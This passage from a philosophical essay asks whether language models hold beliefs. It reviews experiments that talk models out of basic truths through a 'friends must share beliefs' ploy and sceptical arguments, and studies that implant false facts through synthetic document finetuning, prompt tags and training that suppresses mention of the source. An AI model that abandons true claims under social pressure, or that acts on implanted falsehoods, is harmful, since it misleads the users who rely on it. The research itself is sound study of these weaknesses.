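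Older and smaller models scored much lower and treated equivalent prompts differently. For instance, they often required a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to take the same action under a stated threshold. These differences were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder compared. They concluded that "belief" is a useful description of highly capable models, though not necessarily of early ones.

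This is close to what Dennett requires, since attributing the belief helps predict behaviour. It also bears on Lewis's Rationalization Principle, because changing the prize works like changing what an agent wants, and the same degree of belief has to combine sensibly with each prize. The experiment can't show that some state inside the model does the combining, which functionalists would also like to claim. Every prompt repeated the whole patient profile, so a model could have worked out the risk afresh each time, just as a calculator can give the same answer twice without storing it.

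A further experiment came closer to identifying a state. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The written reasoning therefore influenced later answers as a belief formed by deliberation would. But this also means that two conversations with the same model may contain different beliefs. All these tests concerned single decisions on questions with two possible answers. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

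### Basic claims under pressure

A model's degree of belief might predict sixteen answers and still vanish as soon as somebody argues with the model. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five claims: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They chose claims that other beliefs depend on. Someone who gave up 2 + 2 = 4, for example, would have to rethink all counting and measurement. The claim about Madrid was the least central of the five. The researchers counted a model as giving way if it accepted the opposite claim or openly suspended judgement.

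All eight models released by October 2025 gave way, usually after three to eight turns of conversation. The researchers only had to get a model to agree that it and the user were friends or partners, then insist that partners must share their beliefs. By February 2026, some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted this. The researchers then argued that a model's confidence comes only from its training data, that it can't check its reasoning without relying on that reasoning, and that it therefore can't justify rejecting any claim. When that also failed, they described to the model how it argued, for example by pointing out that it always conceded a point and then avoided the conclusion. Every model eventually gave way to at least one approach.

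The result shows that the models could be argued out of these claims, but not how easily. Sokol and colleagues held five conversations for each model and claim and counted a model as having given up the claim if it did so in any of them, so their count doesn't show how often this happened. They also didn't try the same arguments on people. Companies have since released newer versions of these models, so the conversations only record how older versions responded.

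A model that writes "The Earth is flat" may also be playing along. GPT-4o went on to describe ships receding across a vast plain, as someone who believed the claim or someone telling a story might. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to treat the claim as hypothetical and excluded openly hypothetical answers, but acknowledge that some of the remaining answers could have been unannounced pretence. It would help to test whether the model then uses the claim in another task, such as planning a flight from Chile to Australia. If its route made sense only on a flat Earth, any pretence would at least have spread beyond the conversation's subject.

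Ganapini's minimum requirement for belief is that the mind tries to remove a conflict once it detects one. The models did quite well by that standard, since they abandoned a claim to resolve a contradiction with something they had just conceded. The objection is that they abandoned the wrong claim. People tend to protect beliefs like 2 + 2 = 4 even when they can't answer an objection, sometimes by inventing excuses, whereas the models defended them only while they had a rebuttal. A psychofunctionalist can count this as a difference from human belief, and a rationalist can add that the models reasoned badly, because we have better reason to accept 2 + 2 = 4 than to accept any premise of a sceptical argument. The behaviour falls short by both standards, so the experiment gives no reason to choose between them.

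### Training a false fact into a model

The most direct way to test whether a belief connects with an open-ended set of others is to add one and see what changes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when recipes usually call for about 350°F. They compared telling the model the fact in a persuasive prompt, editing its weights directly, and training it on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, written as if the fact were true. Researchers call the last method synthetic document finetuning.

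Slocum and colleagues tested how far a false fact spread by asking questions that didn't mention it. For the cake fact, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last at the temperatures bakers use. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Direct editing worked badly, while prompting and document training both affected answers several steps removed from the fact. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

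Prompting and document training produced different results when the researchers challenged the model. They told it that it had learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that stated the fact, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. The prompted model often abandoned the fact, which suggests that it had been following an instruction. The model trained on documents usually kept the fact and sometimes argued back. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, having the model reason for longer before answering made almost no difference.

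Document training worked less well on facts that contradict basic science. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Elga and Rayo's idea of fragmentation describes this well, since the information was available for one purpose and not for another. It is harder to say whether the model believed the law. Schwitzgebel could say there is no fact of the matter, because the model fits only part of the stereotype for that belief.

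Slocum and colleagues also tested the implanted facts with an ordinary truth probe, which usually classed them as true, whether they had come from a prompt or from documents. But the model abandoned the prompted facts under pressure, so a belief may not last even if a probe classes it as true. They then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to separate the two. These probes identified most of the false facts, but missed the most plausible ones. Even when a probe identifies a fact as false, the model may not disbelieve it, because the artificial documents may have left other traces. The documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and one of the probes seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was.

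The spread of the cake fact is less impressive if the documents had already spelled out its consequences. Each set of documents started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, including some of what would follow. The researchers had a good reason to include these consequences, because the bare fact doesn't determine them. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the length of the year might change, or something else might keep it the same. What follows from a belief depends on what else one keeps fixed, which is Quine's point about evidence in reverse. So somebody had to decide what the rest of the world would be like before anyone could say which answers fitted it.

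### Newer tests of how a fact spreads

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) partly answers the worry that models only repeat consequences they have been taught. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B either on a single repeated sentence or on varied examples of the same fact. Models trained only on the repeated sentence could recite it but were much worse at applying it, combining it with other facts, or saying what would follow if it were different. Training on varied paraphrases and simple questions gave the models a more varied causal history and improved these uses, even when the training included no worked applications. A model that can only recite "the shop shuts at six" is in the position of Stich's Alice with "E = mc²".

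Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a single model treat any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt as something it already knew. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of invented facts, each document preceded by its fact, and tested it on facts that were not in its training data. One was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A model that accepts this should allow for altitude when asked to plan a trip to Canada's capital. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on the new fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. But when the user objected repeatedly, the model stopped relying on such facts more readily than models trained on one fact each.

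This measure counts an answer as a failure if it names the prompt as the source of the fact. This is meant to exclude models that are only playing along, but Ada can say that the radio forecast rain and still believe it will rain. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not naming the prompt, and they acknowledge that this may have taught it only to leave out the source. They therefore also used a Jacobian lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into words. When the original model processed a false fact, words like "false" and "wrong" tended to appear in the translation. In the trained model, they appeared no more often for false facts than for true ones. This is evidence against the idea that the trained model was marking the fact as false and going along with it. Their conclusions apply to fairly small models, and a more capable one might register that the fact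 conflicts with what it has already learned.

Training a model on some effects of a belief can also produce other effects of that belief. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained ten models on immediate reactions that would go with a certain belief. All ten then made choices closer to that belief in other kinds of response, which they had not been trained on. A general shift in mood can't fully explain this, because the trained belief accounted for 46% to 52% of the choices that shared its positive or negative tone, compared with 33% if those choices had been spread evenly over the three available beliefs. A functionalist would expect something like this if one state causes several kinds of response, though training could also have strengthened many separate associations.

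*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) gives the clearest measure of where spreading stops. Its researchers trained networks of the kind used in language models on small artificial worlds in which some facts follow from others. As in addition, the order and grouping of steps made no difference, so a network that had learned where some routes led could in principle work out where others did. A fact of depth 1 followed directly from facts in the training data, a fact of depth 2 depended on an unseen fact of depth 1, and so on. Networks trained to predict single steps recovered none of the unseen facts. Those trained on combinations of two steps did better near the surface:

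| Depth of the unseen fact | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 5 and beyond | no better than chance |

These networks could not reason in writing, and a language model that can may do much better. But the table makes more precise Cherniak's claim that a believer makes some of the inferences it would be rational to make. A functionalist could use a curve of this kind to describe how far consequences spread in a particular system without saying how far they ought to spread.

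### What a measure of coherence presupposes

The functionalist's curve still relies on logic, because someone has to know which facts follow from which to calculate the percentages. The other experiments also needed a standard of what ought to follow from what. Herrmann and Levinstein used logic and probability theory, and Smolin and Wilder used decision theory. Sokol and colleagues relied on a view about which claims a sceptical argument should be able to overturn. Slocum and colleagues used another model to judge which answers would fit a world with hotter ovens.

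Rationalists can argue that the standard is part of what the experiments measure. If training a model on the cake fact had made it recommend umbrellas more often, the fact would have spread to a distant subject, but nobody would say that the model believed it more deeply. When Slocum and colleagues trained models without mixing in ordinary web pages, the models brought up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions, and the researchers treated this as a fault. Sutradhar and Roger found that training a model on one false fact made it worse at telling real things from invented ones, and they counted that as damage. Both teams wanted the fact to affect only the answers it was relevant to.

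Functionalists can reply, as Fodor and Rey did about people, that only researchers need the standard. Researchers use it to decide which questions to ask, and the answers depend on how the model works.

This reply is strongest where researchers have written out the whole standard. Smolin and Wilder's one-line formula contains no normative word, but its requirement that β be positive shows what the norm contributes. If a model reliably accepted bets it expected to lose and declined bets it expected to win, an observer who allowed β to be negative could predict its choices from *z* perfectly well. Because Smolin and Wilder required β to be positive, the model would score badly despite being predictable. They based the requirement on decision theory, which says that someone who wants points should take the bets that are likely to win them. Lewis would answer that beliefs and desires also tend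 to *cause* such choices, and that a state which regularly caused the opposite would not occupy the role of belief. In this narrow setting, the norm and the causal description pick out the same pattern, so the functionalist loses nothing by using the description.

Smolin and Wilder also thought that even a model that consistently used the wrong threshold for bets could have degrees of belief, as long as its choices varied systematically with *z*. That favours Jackman's view that we attribute beliefs by a standard well below perfect rationality.

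Nobody has written down a comparable standard for the implanted facts. The teams had language models judge which answers fitted the false world. A functionalist could therefore define the appropriate effects of a belief as those a judging model would accept. The model is a program, so a finite causal procedure already sorts appropriate effects from inappropriate ones in cases nobody listed. But the model can be wrong. Sutradhar and Roger checked a sample of their judge's decisions by hand, which would have been pointless if "appropriate" just meant "accepted by the judge". Replacing the model with human checkers wouldn't solve the problem, since they can be wrong too. Stich could accept their verdicts anyway, because his standard is similarity to our own thinking. Other functionalists would need to say what makes a judge's decision a mistake.

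The experiments also create a difficulty for rationalists who think coherence is enough. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe by requiring little more than coherent labels, and Herrmann and Levinstein found that changes of wording easily disrupted it. They argued that too many things inside a model could be coherent without being its beliefs, such as a record of what most people say. To choose among these candidates, researchers have to find out which one affects what the model writes, which is a causal question. Davidson could agree, since he thought that beliefs cause actions, but an account that mentioned only norms would not determine which candidate to choose.

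It is also uncertain whether the norms apply to language models. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that models learn from text by countless people who contradict one another, so it is unclear why their states ought to be logically coherent. It adds that the probabilities a model calculates are for the next word and don't measure how strongly it believes anything. Smolin and Wilder weakened the second worry by inferring degrees of belief from decisions, without using word probabilities. The worry about coherence remains, because an experiment that finds 95% of a model's answers consistent can't show that the other 5% are mistakes. When Ada contradicts herself, we call it a mistake because we already take her to be a believer, but whether a model is a believer is what the experiment was supposed to find out. A functionalist can stop at the percentage, which measures how closely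 the model's states match the role, while a rationalist also has to explain why the model is answerable for the 5%.
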